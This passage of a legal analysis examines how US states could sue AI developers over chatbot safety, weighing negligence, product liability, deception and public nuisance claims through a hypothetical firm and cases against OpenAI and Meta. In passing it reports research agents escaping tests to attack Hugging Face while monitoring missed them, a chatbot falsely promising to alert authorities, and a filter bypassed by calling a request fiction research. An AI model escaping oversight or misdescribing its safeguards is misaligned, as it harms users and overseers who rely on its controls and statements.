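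Courts treat compliance with regulation much as they treat custom. It is evidence of care, but not conclusive, because legislators usually set a minimum and cannot foresee every danger. A statute can give compliance more weight by creating a presumption of reasonable care, though the presumptions in Texas and Colorado applied only to claims under the acts that created them. Breaking a rule often has a stronger effect than following one, because in many states violating a safety statute can itself establish carelessness.

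In a negligence case, a jury could consider Larkfield's one-month promise as evidence that somebody at the company thought a month was sensible. But the promise is neither an industry custom nor a regulation, and courts usually don't treat a company's own policy as the legal standard, because a company could then reduce its legal risk by setting itself a low one. The broken promise is therefore only part of the evidence for negligence, whereas a deception claim could rest entirely on it.

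### Recklessness and the double effect of testing

Gross negligence and recklessness require an extreme lack of care, conscious disregard of a serious known risk, or both, depending on the state. Real safeguards help a developer most against these claims. A company whose filter stops 95% of dangerous requests is not indifferent to danger, even if a more careful company would have tested for longer.

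That can change if the week of testing revealed the flaw. Suppose that on the fifth day a tester reports that the filter fails whenever a user says the question is research for a story. An engineer estimates that fixing it will take two weeks. The chief executive reads both messages and keeps the launch date. The filter works as well as before, but the state now has written proof that Larkfield knew of a specific danger and released the model anyway.

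Testing can show that a developer cared about a risk, but it can also show that the developer knew about it. Florida cites warnings from OpenAI's own scientists in its gross negligence count to show that the company knew of the risk.

If Larkfield had done no testing, the state would find it harder to prove that the company consciously disregarded this flaw. But that protection is limited, because a developer that did no testing would have great difficulty defending a negligence claim, and in some states it might be grossly negligent as well.

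A court can also infer that a company knew about a danger without having the company's own test results. The California Court of Appeal did so in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a public nuisance case over lead paint. California had to prove that three paint companies actually knew that lead paint inside homes endangered children. The judges relied partly on a 1910 congressional hearing, a speech published by an industry official in 1914, and information that a trade association had sent to its members in the 1930s. They reasoned that industry leaders must have known about a hazard that was well known within the industry.

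The companies argued that they could not have known how small an amount of lead was harmful, because the relevant blood test did not exist yet. The judges answered that the companies needed to know only that the paint posed a serious risk to children, not exactly how it harmed them.

By this reasoning, Larkfield could hardly deny knowing that a chatbot might encourage self-harm, after years of lawsuits and published research on the subject. It could more plausibly deny knowing that its filter failed when users mentioned a story. Showing that a company *should* have known is also not enough to meet the standard.

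A developer can't safely avoid the double effect by testing less, but it can act on what its tests find. If Larkfield had delayed the launch for two weeks to fix the flaw, the tester's report would be excellent evidence of care. Launching with the flaw might also have been defensible if the danger was minor and Larkfield had written down its reasons. Companies routinely sell products with known imperfections, but a jury is much more likely to call that decision reckless when the danger is grave and the repair is cheap.

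### Design defect

Strict liability depends on whether the chatbot was defective, so in principle Larkfield's short test, broken promise and good faith are irrelevant. The state must also persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, which OpenAI disputes in the private suits over the Florida State University shooting.

The Florida Attorney General relies on three ways of showing that a design is defective:

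- The product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a normal or foreseeable way.
- The risks of the design outweigh its benefits.
- A reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the harm.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a good filter can work against the developer. A user who has seen Larkfield's chatbot refuse 19 dangerous requests may reasonably trust its answer to the twentieth. Advertising the filter would raise users' expectations further.

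The filter helps more when a court weighs risks against benefits, because stopping 95% of dangerous requests reduces the risk. Florida lists human extinction among ChatGPT's risks, citing OpenAI's warnings. Extinction would outweigh almost any benefit, but it is hard to see how today's chatbot design creates that risk. The state's allegations about self-harm and addiction are much easier to connect to the product.

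The dispute over alternative designs will probably be the most technical. Suppose Larkfield could also have reached 98% by making the filter stricter, which would stop 30,000 more dangerous requests a year. If users make a billion harmless requests in that time, and the stricter filter wrongly refuses one more in every thousand, it would turn away a million more of them. Some would come from nurses asking about overdoses or parents worried about a child. A jury might still prefer the stricter filter, because a refusal is usually an annoyance and a dangerous answer can lead to a death. The jury would need both error rates to decide, and a developer that measured only how many dangerous requests got through would have trouble defending its choice.

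Only some of the alternatives Florida proposes are different product designs. A chatbot without the features that allegedly cause harm would be one. Florida also says OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, but those are changes to how the company is run. To win its design claim with that argument, the state would have to explain what the scientists would have changed in the product.

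### Failure to warn

A failure-to-warn claim usually requires a danger that the company knew or should have known about, an inadequate warning, and harm that a proper warning would have prevented. Florida brings this claim as strict liability but still alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger, so test results can help the state here as well.

Larkfield's filter does not replace a warning, because users still face the 5% of dangerous requests that get through. The filter may make a warning more necessary, since people relax when they believe something is protecting them. A parent who read that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would not learn that it answers one dangerous request in 20. Larkfield could not easily argue that a warning would be too expensive, because adding a sentence to a sign-up page costs almost nothing.

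The company's better defence to a failure-to-warn claim is that a warning would not have changed anything, because small print is unlikely to stop a teenager in crisis. A parent might have acted on a warning, though, so the claim is stronger where the parent chose the app or set up the account. Even a clear warning does not generally excuse a dangerous design that the company could reasonably have made safer.

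OpenAI has also faced a claim that it should have warned other people about a dangerous user, which is different from a claim that it should have warned users about a product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Courts impose such a duty only in limited circumstances. The classic example is a therapist whose patient threatens someone.

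Monitoring gives a developer a chance to prevent an attack, but if its software flags a user's messages and nobody acts, the company will find it harder to say that it could not have known. Switching the monitoring off is also legally risky, because its absence could support a negligence claim.

### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is an interference with a right that the public shares. States disagree sharply about whether it covers harm from products, so the outcome of a claim may depend more on which state's law applies than on how good the developer's safeguards are.

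In California's lead paint case, a trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to address lead paint in homes across ten cities and counties. The California Court of Appeal upheld their liability but told the trial court to recalculate the fund, because the evidence did not support the claim for homes built after 1950. The California Supreme Court refused to hear the companies' appeal in February 2018, according to Neltner's *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (2017, later updated).

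The state had to prove that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing that this use was hazardous. Selling a dangerous product or failing to warn about it was not enough. The companies could not defend themselves by saying that the paint was legal, because a court can find a public nuisance even if no statute or regulation prohibits the product, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017).

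Oklahoma went the other way. After a 33-day trial, a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards the state's opioid crisis. The Oklahoma Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021) reversed the judgment for three reasons:

- Selling a product rarely violates a public right. A large number of individual injuries does not become a communal one, like the pollution of drinking water.
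- A manufacturer does not control its product after selling it, so it cannot end the nuisance.
- A manufacturer could be liable forever for something it sold decades ago.

This was the first appellate decision on whether states could bring such claims against opioid manufacturers, according to FDLI's *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, and most trial courts had let similar claims go ahead. The Ohio Supreme Court has since barred such claims on a different ground, holding in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024) that the state's product liability statute had abolished all common-law public nuisance claims arising from the sale of a product.

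The Oklahoma court's reasoning about control does not fit a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers. Johnson & Johnson could not change its pills after pharmacists had dispensed them, and it had sold only 3% of the opioids prescribed in the state. Larkfield supplies every answer its chatbot gives and could improve the filter for every user overnight. Its continuing control also weakens the concern about endless liability for old sales. A developer that publishes downloadable models is in a position much closer to Johnson & Johnson's.

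The public-right objection is harder to overcome. Larkfield's 50,000 dangerous answers went to individuals in separate conversations, and an Oklahoma judge would probably see them as private problems. In that case, the quality of the filter would hardly matter, because the state would lose before anybody examined it.

In California, the state would have to connect Larkfield's marketing to a use that Larkfield knew was dangerous. Promoting the chatbot to teenagers as a companion after tests had shown that it encouraged self-harm might be enough, but promoting it for homework probably would not be. A strong filter would help Larkfield by making the advertised use less hazardous, but the state could still use test results to prove actual knowledge of the danger.

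Unlike the paint companies, which advertised their paint, OpenAI did not advertise its tests of agents. In its suit against OpenAI, California can argue that it shouldn't need to prove promotion, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, while the paint companies only supplied a product that others used.

A recent case over social media favours the states. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge compared Meta's platforms to factories, and the psychological harm to children to pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). He ordered Meta to fund a $567 million programme to address the youth mental health crisis, Lopez reports in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (2026). The comparison with pollution counters the view that many private injuries cannot add up to a public one. Meta has said it will appeal.

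Meta's teen accounts on Instagram already limit who can contact young users and what they can see, and let parents set time limits, but the judge ordered stronger protections. He did not restrict autoplay and infinite scrolling because competitors use them too, and restricting only Meta would have harmed it. Industry custom therefore limited the remedy, though it had not protected Meta from liability.

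As pleaded, Florida's nuisance count against OpenAI requires less knowledge than California's lead paint ruling. Florida defines a public nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, and alleges that OpenAI knew *or should have known* that ChatGPT would create one. If the court accepts that wording, a developer's good intentions will do little to protect it. Its safeguards would still be relevant to whether any harm to public health is continuing and requires a court order to end it.

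### The claims compared

| Claim | What the state must prove | What a real safeguard does | Larkfield's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | Helps only if it makes the statement true | Weak: it promised a month and tested for a week |
| Fraud | A knowingly or recklessly false statement, reliance and loss | May reduce the loss | Weak if it left the promise online after launch; the state must still prove reliance and loss |
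| Unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and benefits do not outweigh | Reduces the injury; user controls can make it avoidable | Uncertain: depends on whether the practice is selling a chatbot or releasing it early |
| Negligence | A duty, a lack of reasonable care, causation and damage | Strong evidence of care, but a cheap missing precaution can outweigh it | Weak on the invented figures, mainly because testing stopped at release |
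| Gross negligence or recklessness | An extreme lack of care, conscious disregard of a serious known risk, or both | Helps most here, unless test results show that the company ignored a danger | Strong, unless the tester's report reached the chief executive |
| Design defect | A defective design that caused harm | Reduces the risk, but can raise consumers' expectations | Uncertain: depends on whether a better filter was practical |
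| Failure to warn | A known or knowable danger, an inadequate warning and harm that a proper one would have prevented | Does not replace a warning about the failures that remain | Weak if it never disclosed the 5%, though causation may be hard to prove |
| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with a public right; in California's lead paint case, also actual knowledge and promotion | Makes the promoted use less hazardous, but testing can prove knowledge | Strong in Oklahoma; in California, depends on what it knew and how it marketed the chatbot |

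## How asserted controls are compared with practice

Larkfield's broken promise was easy to spot because it named a length of time. Developers usually describe their safety controls more loosely, so a state and a developer may disagree about what the developer promised as well as what it did. A court can work through the disagreement in five steps:

1. Identify the exact statement, with its date, its audience and the products it covers.
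2. Decide whether the statement is specific enough to be false or is mere sales talk.
3. Establish what the company knew on that date.
4. Find out what the company did.
5. Ask whether the gap between statement and conduct mattered to the people who saw the statement.

Identifying a statement takes more care online than in print, because a company can change a web page at any time. The Florida Attorney General notes that OpenAI once described ChatGPT's memory feature as making the chatbot "more helpful as you chat" and has since changed the wording. Florida took most of its web quotations from pages it opened on 1 June 2026, the day it sued. Those quotations show what OpenAI was telling people that day. To show what a parent read in 2024, the state needs archived copies or OpenAI's own publishing records.

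A chatbot can also describe safeguards that do not exist. Florida repeats an allegation about Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide. ChatGPT had allegedly told him that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent attempt, but then did not alert them. OpenAI might argue that no employee made this promise. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund rules.

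The date of a safety statement matters because a company learns more about a model as it tests it and people use it. A company may believe a statement in March and know by May that it is false. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, also considers an advertising claim deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it, even if the claim later proves true. A footnote in the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) describes this position. A developer that called an untested chatbot safe could therefore be liable even if the chatbot turned out to be safe.

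States often have an advantage in showing that the gap between a developer's stated controls and its practice mattered. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims and its claims about safety matter to consumers, and Florida's courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations when they apply FDUTPA. OpenAI can still try to rebut the presumption, for example with surveys showing that parents never noticed a statement.

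### Sales talk and specific claims

"Puffery" is the legal term for praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would take it as fact. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a claim of fact when used in advertisements that made misleading comparisons with Pizza Hut's sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost the case because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought.

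Florida quotes both vague and testable statements by OpenAI. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which is probably puffery because nobody could say exactly what would make it false. OpenAI also claimed that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks. An expert can test that claim by giving the same tasks to people and to the agent.

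### Three statements about safety

OpenAI states on its website that safety is "core to our mission", and Florida cites this as part of what it alleges is a false assurance that ChatGPT is safe. A court could easily treat the statement as puffery, because a mission can have several core parts and OpenAI's definition of safety, "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", is broad enough to cover almost any precaution.

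A claim that safety comes first is easier to test, because a company can have only one highest priority. In September 2025, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, responded to a warning from two attorneys general by saying, "Safety is our highest priority," according to SHOOTonline. Jan Leike had told an earlier board that safety came third, but he left the company 16 months before Taylor spoke. To test Taylor's claim, a state would need evidence from 2025, preferably budgets and launch decisions rather than another person's opinion.

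Even if "core to our mission" is puffery, it may affect how people understand a more specific claim. A parent who reads it beside "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" might reasonably expect more than a weak filter. The pizza slogan similarly took on a factual meaning from the advertisements around it.

The statement "We test every model before release" is specific enough that one untested release would make it false. Florida alleges that at a December 2022 board meeting, Altman failed to mention a product release that had not completed a required safety review. To use that release to prove such a statement false, the state would have to show that OpenAI was making the statement at the time, that the product counted as a model, and that an incomplete review meant it was untested.

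The same statement would be literally true of GPT-4o even if OpenAI tested it for only a week. A literally true statement can still be deceptive, but the state would have to argue that people understand "test" to mean enough testing to find serious dangers. Florida makes that argument by accusing OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT gets *adequate* safety testing. The statement also covers only released models, so it would not help California with the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

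A developer's promise not to release models above a certain risk level covers future conduct, so the state has to compare each release with the version of the policy in force that day. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company would release only models that it rated medium risk or lower after adding safeguards. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, so the 2023 rule would be the wrong one to apply to a 2026 release. In the revision, the company said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

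The developer also usually judges the model's risk level itself. Suppose its policy bars releasing any model that succeeds at more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model succeeds in 46 of 100 attempts. The developer can truthfully report a score below the limit. But with so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 56%. A thousand attempts at the same success rate would narrow the range to about 43% to 49%. If the developer could have run a thousand attempts cheaply but stopped at a hundred, a court should give the score less weight.

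### Where the proof comes from

A state can usually find a company's statements about its controls in public sources. Proving what the company knew and did is harder, and each source of evidence has weaknesses.

| Source | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoenas | The company's own records, before a lawsuit starts | The company may resist or redact, as California alleges OpenAI did |
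| Internal messages | What particular people knew, and when | A worried guess can look like an established finding |
| Testing logs | Which version the company tested, for how long and with what result | They do not show dangers that nobody tested for |
| Published system cards, the reports that accompany new models | What the company told the public about its tests and the risks | The company chooses what to include |
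| Incident records | How often a control failed | Companies define incidents differently, and better monitoring finds more of them |
| Former employees | How the company made its decisions, and which records to ask for | They may have left too early, or have a grievance |
| Outside evaluators | An independent measurement of a model | They may see only the versions the developer gives them |
| The state's own test accounts | What the product did for an ordinary user on a given day | They show little about earlier versions or the company's knowledge |

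These sources are most useful together. A test account might show that a 13-year-old can get dangerous advice today, a testing log might show that the company saw the same failure before launch, and a message might show that an executive read the log. Without the log and the message, the state has evidence that the product is unsafe but not that the company knew.

Incident records are easy to misread because a developer that monitors every test may record 80 incidents while a careless competitor records none. The number of incidents therefore has to be compared with the number of tests and the thoroughness of the monitoring.

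### Employees, trade secrets and lawyers

Former employees are often the first to say publicly that a company's practice differs from its promises. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI ended this practice after the press reported it. In June 2024, several former employees wrote in an open letter, which Florida cites, that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

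California law generally protects an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a supervisor. SB 53 adds protection for staff who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. A marketing employee who knew that an advertisement was false would have to rely on the general law. People who go to journalists usually have less protection. This is a problem for Florida because much of its account of OpenAI's decisions comes from the press, and its lawyers may have to persuade anonymous sources to testify under their own names.

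Developers can object that their test methods and monitoring tools are trade secrets, but the objection rarely keeps evidence out of a case altogether. A judge can order the company to hand over the material but let only the lawyers and their experts see it. The most informative evidence about a safeguard can therefore remain sealed from the public. Federal law also protects a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation.

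Legal privilege is a stronger barrier. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so an engineer can't make a test result privileged by copying a lawyer into the email. Companies often have lawyers commission incident investigations, hoping to keep the reports private. This failed for the bank Capital One after a data breach in 2019. A judge ordered it to hand over a security firm's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway.

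Florida quotes a message in which OpenAI's general counsel disputed Altman's account of the legal advice. OpenAI could argue that the message is privileged because it concerned legal advice, and that its leak to a magazine did not waive the privilege. But if OpenAI defended the missing safety review by saying its lawyers had approved the omission, it would normally have to disclose what they said.

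### Repairs made after the harm

Plaintiffs generally cannot use a later repair to prove earlier carelessness, which limits how Kentucky can use Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. The rule encourages repairs and keeps out weak evidence of fault, since even a careful company learns from an accident it could not have foreseen.

A plaintiff can use a repair to prove that a precaution was practical, that the defendant controlled the product, or that a witness's testimony was wrong. States differ on whether their limits on repair evidence apply to strict product liability. Florida's rule also bars the use of a repair to prove a product defect, while the California Supreme Court held in 1974 that its state's rule does not apply to strict liability.

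OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine died. Florida could not use them to prove that OpenAI had been careless in April. But if an OpenAI witness testified that such controls were impractical in April, Florida could ask how the company managed to introduce them by September. The rule applies separately to each injury. For someone hurt in December 2025, the controls were already in place, so both sides could use evidence of how well they worked.

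After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI improved its monitoring and estimated that the new system would have caught the agents in time. The new monitoring is a later repair, but the estimate is also a finding about what went wrong. Many courts admit an investigation's findings but exclude the repairs that followed, so it is harder to predict whether a court would admit it. California may not need the estimate to prove that monitoring was possible, because OpenAI was already monitoring many other training runs before July.

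### What the 2025 warning letters prove

In a letter on 25 August 2025, attorneys general from 44 states and territories warned 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and xAI, that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They also wrote that access to data about users' conversations made the companies "the most immediate line of defense". This anticipates companies claiming they did not know about the harm, since a company that holds the conversations can look for it.

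The August letter was fairly general, however, and much of it concerned Meta's chatbot policies. In its announcement, the National Association of Attorneys General described the letter as a notification that did not propose specific enforcement actions.

The letter of 9 December was much more detailed. In the copy published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), the states described deaths, poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis that reports had linked to chatbots. They warned that failing to add adequate safeguards "may violate our respective laws" and asked the companies to commit to 16 measures by 16 January 2026. These included safety tests before release, a permanent warning on the screen where people type, outside audits, a public log of incidents and protection for employees who raise concerns. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*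 (2025) announced the letter the next day.

The December letter also cited OpenAI's May 2025 account of how an update had made ChatGPT too flattering. The states wrote that developers admitted such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that it did not know of the danger before the states raised it.

The letters prove notice, but they don't prove that the incidents they describe happened. The states took many of those incidents from news reports and lawsuits. The letters also came too late to show what OpenAI knew when it launched GPT-4o or when Raine died. They are more useful against conduct that continued afterwards. For example, OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, about two months after 42 attorneys general had warned it about chatbots that flatter users.

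California and Delaware had given OpenAI a more direct warning in September 2025, after Raine's suicide and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They concluded that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work," as quoted by SHOOTonline. None of these letters concerned agents escaping from tests, so for the July attack California has to rely on OpenAI's own warnings about hacking and the signs its staff saw in May.

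The companies' replies to the December letter may matter as much as the letter itself. If a company agreed to keep a public incident log, for example, a state can compare that new promise with what the company does. A company that refused may have had good reasons, but it can't easily say that nobody suggested the measure.

### Data security promises in *Wyndham*

Courts have compared security promises with practice before. The FTC sued Wyndham, a hotel company, in June 2012 after hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the hackers took payment card information from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud losses.

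In its privacy policy, Wyndham promised "industry standard practices", encryption and commercially reasonable efforts to maintain firewalls. According to the FTC, the company let hotels store card details in readable text, and at least one hotel's system had "micros" as both its username and its password. The Third Circuit emphasised that the FTC accused Wyndham of having no firewalls at critical points in its network, rather than weak ones.

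The trial judge refused to dismiss either the deception or the unfairness claim. Only the unfairness claim went to the appeals court, which let it continue in August 2015. The court still considered the privacy policy relevant, because customers could hardly protect themselves by choosing another hotel if Wyndham had told them its security was normal. A false promise can therefore support an unfairness claim as well as a deception claim.

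Wyndham also argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The judges replied that the law requires companies to weigh costs against benefits and can leave some doubt about what that means in practice. In their view, two attacks should have made it "painfully clear" to the company that its security might fail that cost-benefit test in court. They also noted that the FTC had published a security guide in 2007 and had brought complaints against other companies with similar failings.

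The December letter's list of 16 safeguards resembles that guide. Neither requires any particular measure, but a company can learn from both what regulators consider sensible. The OpenAI case also resembles Wyndham's in that OpenAI's agents had escaped in May, before the July attack, and hackers had broken into Wyndham's network before the later attacks.

The appeals court was reviewing a motion to dismiss, and Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether the company's practice had fallen short of its promises.

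### Child safety claims in *New Mexico v. Meta*

A New Mexico case that made a similar comparison has reached a verdict. The state began investigating Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in 2023 and sued that year under its Unfair Practices Act. Investigators posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how the company responded.

During the nearly seven-week trial in Santa Fe, jurors saw internal messages and safety reports and heard from Meta executives, engineers and former employees. Meta's lawyers argued that the company disclosed the risks and worked to remove harmful material, although some got through. OpenAI has similarly said that "no system can be perfect."

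On 24 March 2026 the jury found against Meta after less than a day of deliberations. It agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience (Fortune, 2026). Jurors also found that the company had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026) reports that the verdict covered both enabling the exploitation and making false statements about safety. The verdict therefore does not show how the jury would have decided a case about false statements alone.

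The jury found that Meta had broken the law wilfully, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). It then had to decide how many violations there were. Expert Institute reports that it found 37,500 on each of two claims and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each:

2 × 37,500 × $5,000 = $375 million

The state had sought much more. Quartz reports that it based its calculation on 208,000 monthly teenage users, a number it said came from Meta. At $5,000 per user on each of the two claims, the total would have been $2.08 billion. A juror said the lower count was the jury's estimate of how many teenagers in the state may have been affected. The jury therefore counted violations by the number of people affected rather than the number of false statements. If a court did the same in an AI case, a developer could owe a very large penalty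 for a single misleading sentence on a popular chatbot's website.

A judge heard the state's request for further orders in a separate, non-jury trial, which SGI Europe reported was due in May. In August he ruled for the state on public nuisance and ordered the $567 million mental health programme and stronger protections for children. Lopez reports that Meta must also delete some accounts and the personal data linked to them. The nuisance ruling addressed continuing harm to the public, so it is less useful than the verdict as a guide to testing a safety promise.

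The two judgments total $942 million, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, so the total is less than six days' profit. Meta has said it will appeal the jury's verdict as well, so both sums could still change on appeal.

### When the same question gets different answers

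Much of this applies to AI developers, which also publish promises, keep internal messages and receive warnings from regulators. The main difference is that a chatbot can answer the same question safely once and dangerously the next time, so a single answer doesn't show how it usually behaves. Florida cites a study in which two people sent ChatGPT very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. ChatGPT advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

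A claimed success rate is much harder to check than Wyndham's promise of firewalls. Larkfield's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, so an investigator who sends it 20 such requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. That answer would disprove a claim that the chatbot *never* gives dangerous advice, but not an advertised rate of 95%. To disprove a claimed rate, such as the error rate behind Texas's settlement with the healthcare AI company Pieces Technologies, a state normally needs hundreds of attempts or more.

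A developer can also be too reassured by a test that finds no failures. If 300 dangerous requests produce no dangerous answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Larkfield receives a million dangerous requests a year, so that rate would mean about 10,000 dangerous answers a year.

An investigator should therefore keep every conversation, not just the alarming ones, and record the date, the model version, the age on the account and whether the memory feature was on. Long conversations need separate tests. Florida also has to separate evidence about ChatGPT from evidence about other products. The state cites a study in which chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month 90% of the time. The study compared ten chatbots, so the figure is the share of chatbots that supported the plan and doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would.

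If OpenAI has kept GPT-4o, a court could order it to restore the model's original instructions, filters and memory settings and run the same conversation a thousand times. That would give a much better estimate of how often the safeguards failed in 2025 than a handful of transcripts. The state's experts would need to supervise, because a small change in the settings could change the result. New Mexico's investigators did not have this option, because nobody can rerun a stranger's decision to contact a child on Instagram.

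Some controls do not vary in this way. Whether monitoring software was running during OpenAI's July tests is a yes-or-no question, and the company's records should show the answer. California's claim about monitoring therefore resembles *Wyndham* more than Florida's claim that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers does, if California can find a clear promise that OpenAI would monitor those tests.

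## Defences that do not depend on safeguards

OpenAI could defeat some claims before a court compares its promises with its practice. It could argue that a user caused the harm, that the Constitution protects what a chatbot writes, or that federal law overrides state law. If a judge rejects those arguments at the start, the state moves closer to trial, even though the court has not yet examined the safeguards.

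No single defence answers every claim.

| Defence | Claims it could defeat | Claims it hardly affects |
|---|---|---|
| User misuse | Negligence and product liability over a crime or suicide | Deceptive advertising; collection of children's data |
| Free speech | Claims over what a chatbot wrote | Deceptive advertising; agents that break into computers |
| Section 230 | Claims over text that somebody else supplied | Claims over the developer's own statements and conduct |
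| Federal pre-emption | Claims under state AI laws, if Congress acts | Claims under general consumer law, unless Congress goes much further |
| Limits on a state's reach | Orders restricting development in other states | Orders protecting the state's own residents |

### Users who commit crimes or harm themselves

In a negligence claim, the defendant's carelessness must have led to the harm and be connected to it closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A developer can argue that a user's decision to commit a crime breaks that connection.

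Judges often answer with a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law. If the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of a crime, the crime does not end the defendant's liability. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. The rule usually doesn't stop a shop that sold the burglar a crowbar from blaming the burglar, because selling crowbars isn't careless.

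The private suits over the Florida State University shooting depend largely on which of these ChatGPT resembles. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She says the company should have built guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. News From The States reports that she calls ChatGPT's replies, in her suit, the "foreseeable result" of a system designed to keep users engaged rather than refuse. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

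OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends that position, pointing out that most people who contemplate suicide don't become mass shooters. A question about what would happen after a campus shooting could come from a student who fears one. The article also notes that nobody has shown that ChatGPT could still use the gunman's earlier conversations when he asked his later questions. His account's memory settings should show whether it could.

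The number of ChatGPT users helps OpenAI answer the claim that it should have alerted somebody. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had conversations as worrying as the gunman's, OpenAI would have to report 9,000 people a week. Almost all of them would never hurt anyone, and the reports would send police to the homes of many frightened students and crime novelists. The argument is much weaker against the claim that ChatGPT should have stopped helping, because a mistaken refusal would delay a novelist by only a few minutes.

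If the families win on causation, OpenAI may be unable to pass much of the blame to the gunman. In 1997 the Florida Supreme Court held that businesses accused of poor security could not reduce their share of the damages by blaming the man who had shot a customer. Legislators changed that rule in 2023, but only for suits against property owners.

Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as a patient or prisoner in the defendant's care. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes a suit against Netflix by the family of a girl who killed herself after the release of a series about a teenager's suicide. The court rejected the claim, noting that California precedents required "a very high degree of foreseeability". OpenAI can use the same standard against the parents of Adam Raine, who can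 reply that Netflix showed every viewer the same programme, while OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages.

A federal judge in Florida was more receptive in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that Setzer's mother had adequately alleged that the defendants owed a duty of care. Florida imposes such a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. Conway also let claims proceed against Google for allegedly supplying components and helping in the wrongdoing. She took the mother's allegations as true for these rulings, and the case settled before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

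A specific warning makes later harm much easier to foresee. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) describes a suit by a woman who says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She asked the court to make OpenAI cut off his access and tell her if he tried to return. OpenAI can reasonably say it doesn't know which users will stalk somebody, but it can't reasonably say that about a user whom a victim has already identified.

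Florida's criminal investigation goes further than any of these suits. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier is relying on a state law that treats anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as a principal, though he admits that applying it to a chatbot is "uncharted territory". An accomplice normally has to intend to help. In 2023 the US Supreme Court also rejected a civil claim that Twitter had aided terrorists who used its site. Tone quotes the court's objection that the claim rested more on "passive nonfeasance" than on misconduct. OpenAI's position is somewhat weaker than Twitter's because ChatGPT wrote the answers itself, but that does not show that anyone at the company intended to help a murderer.

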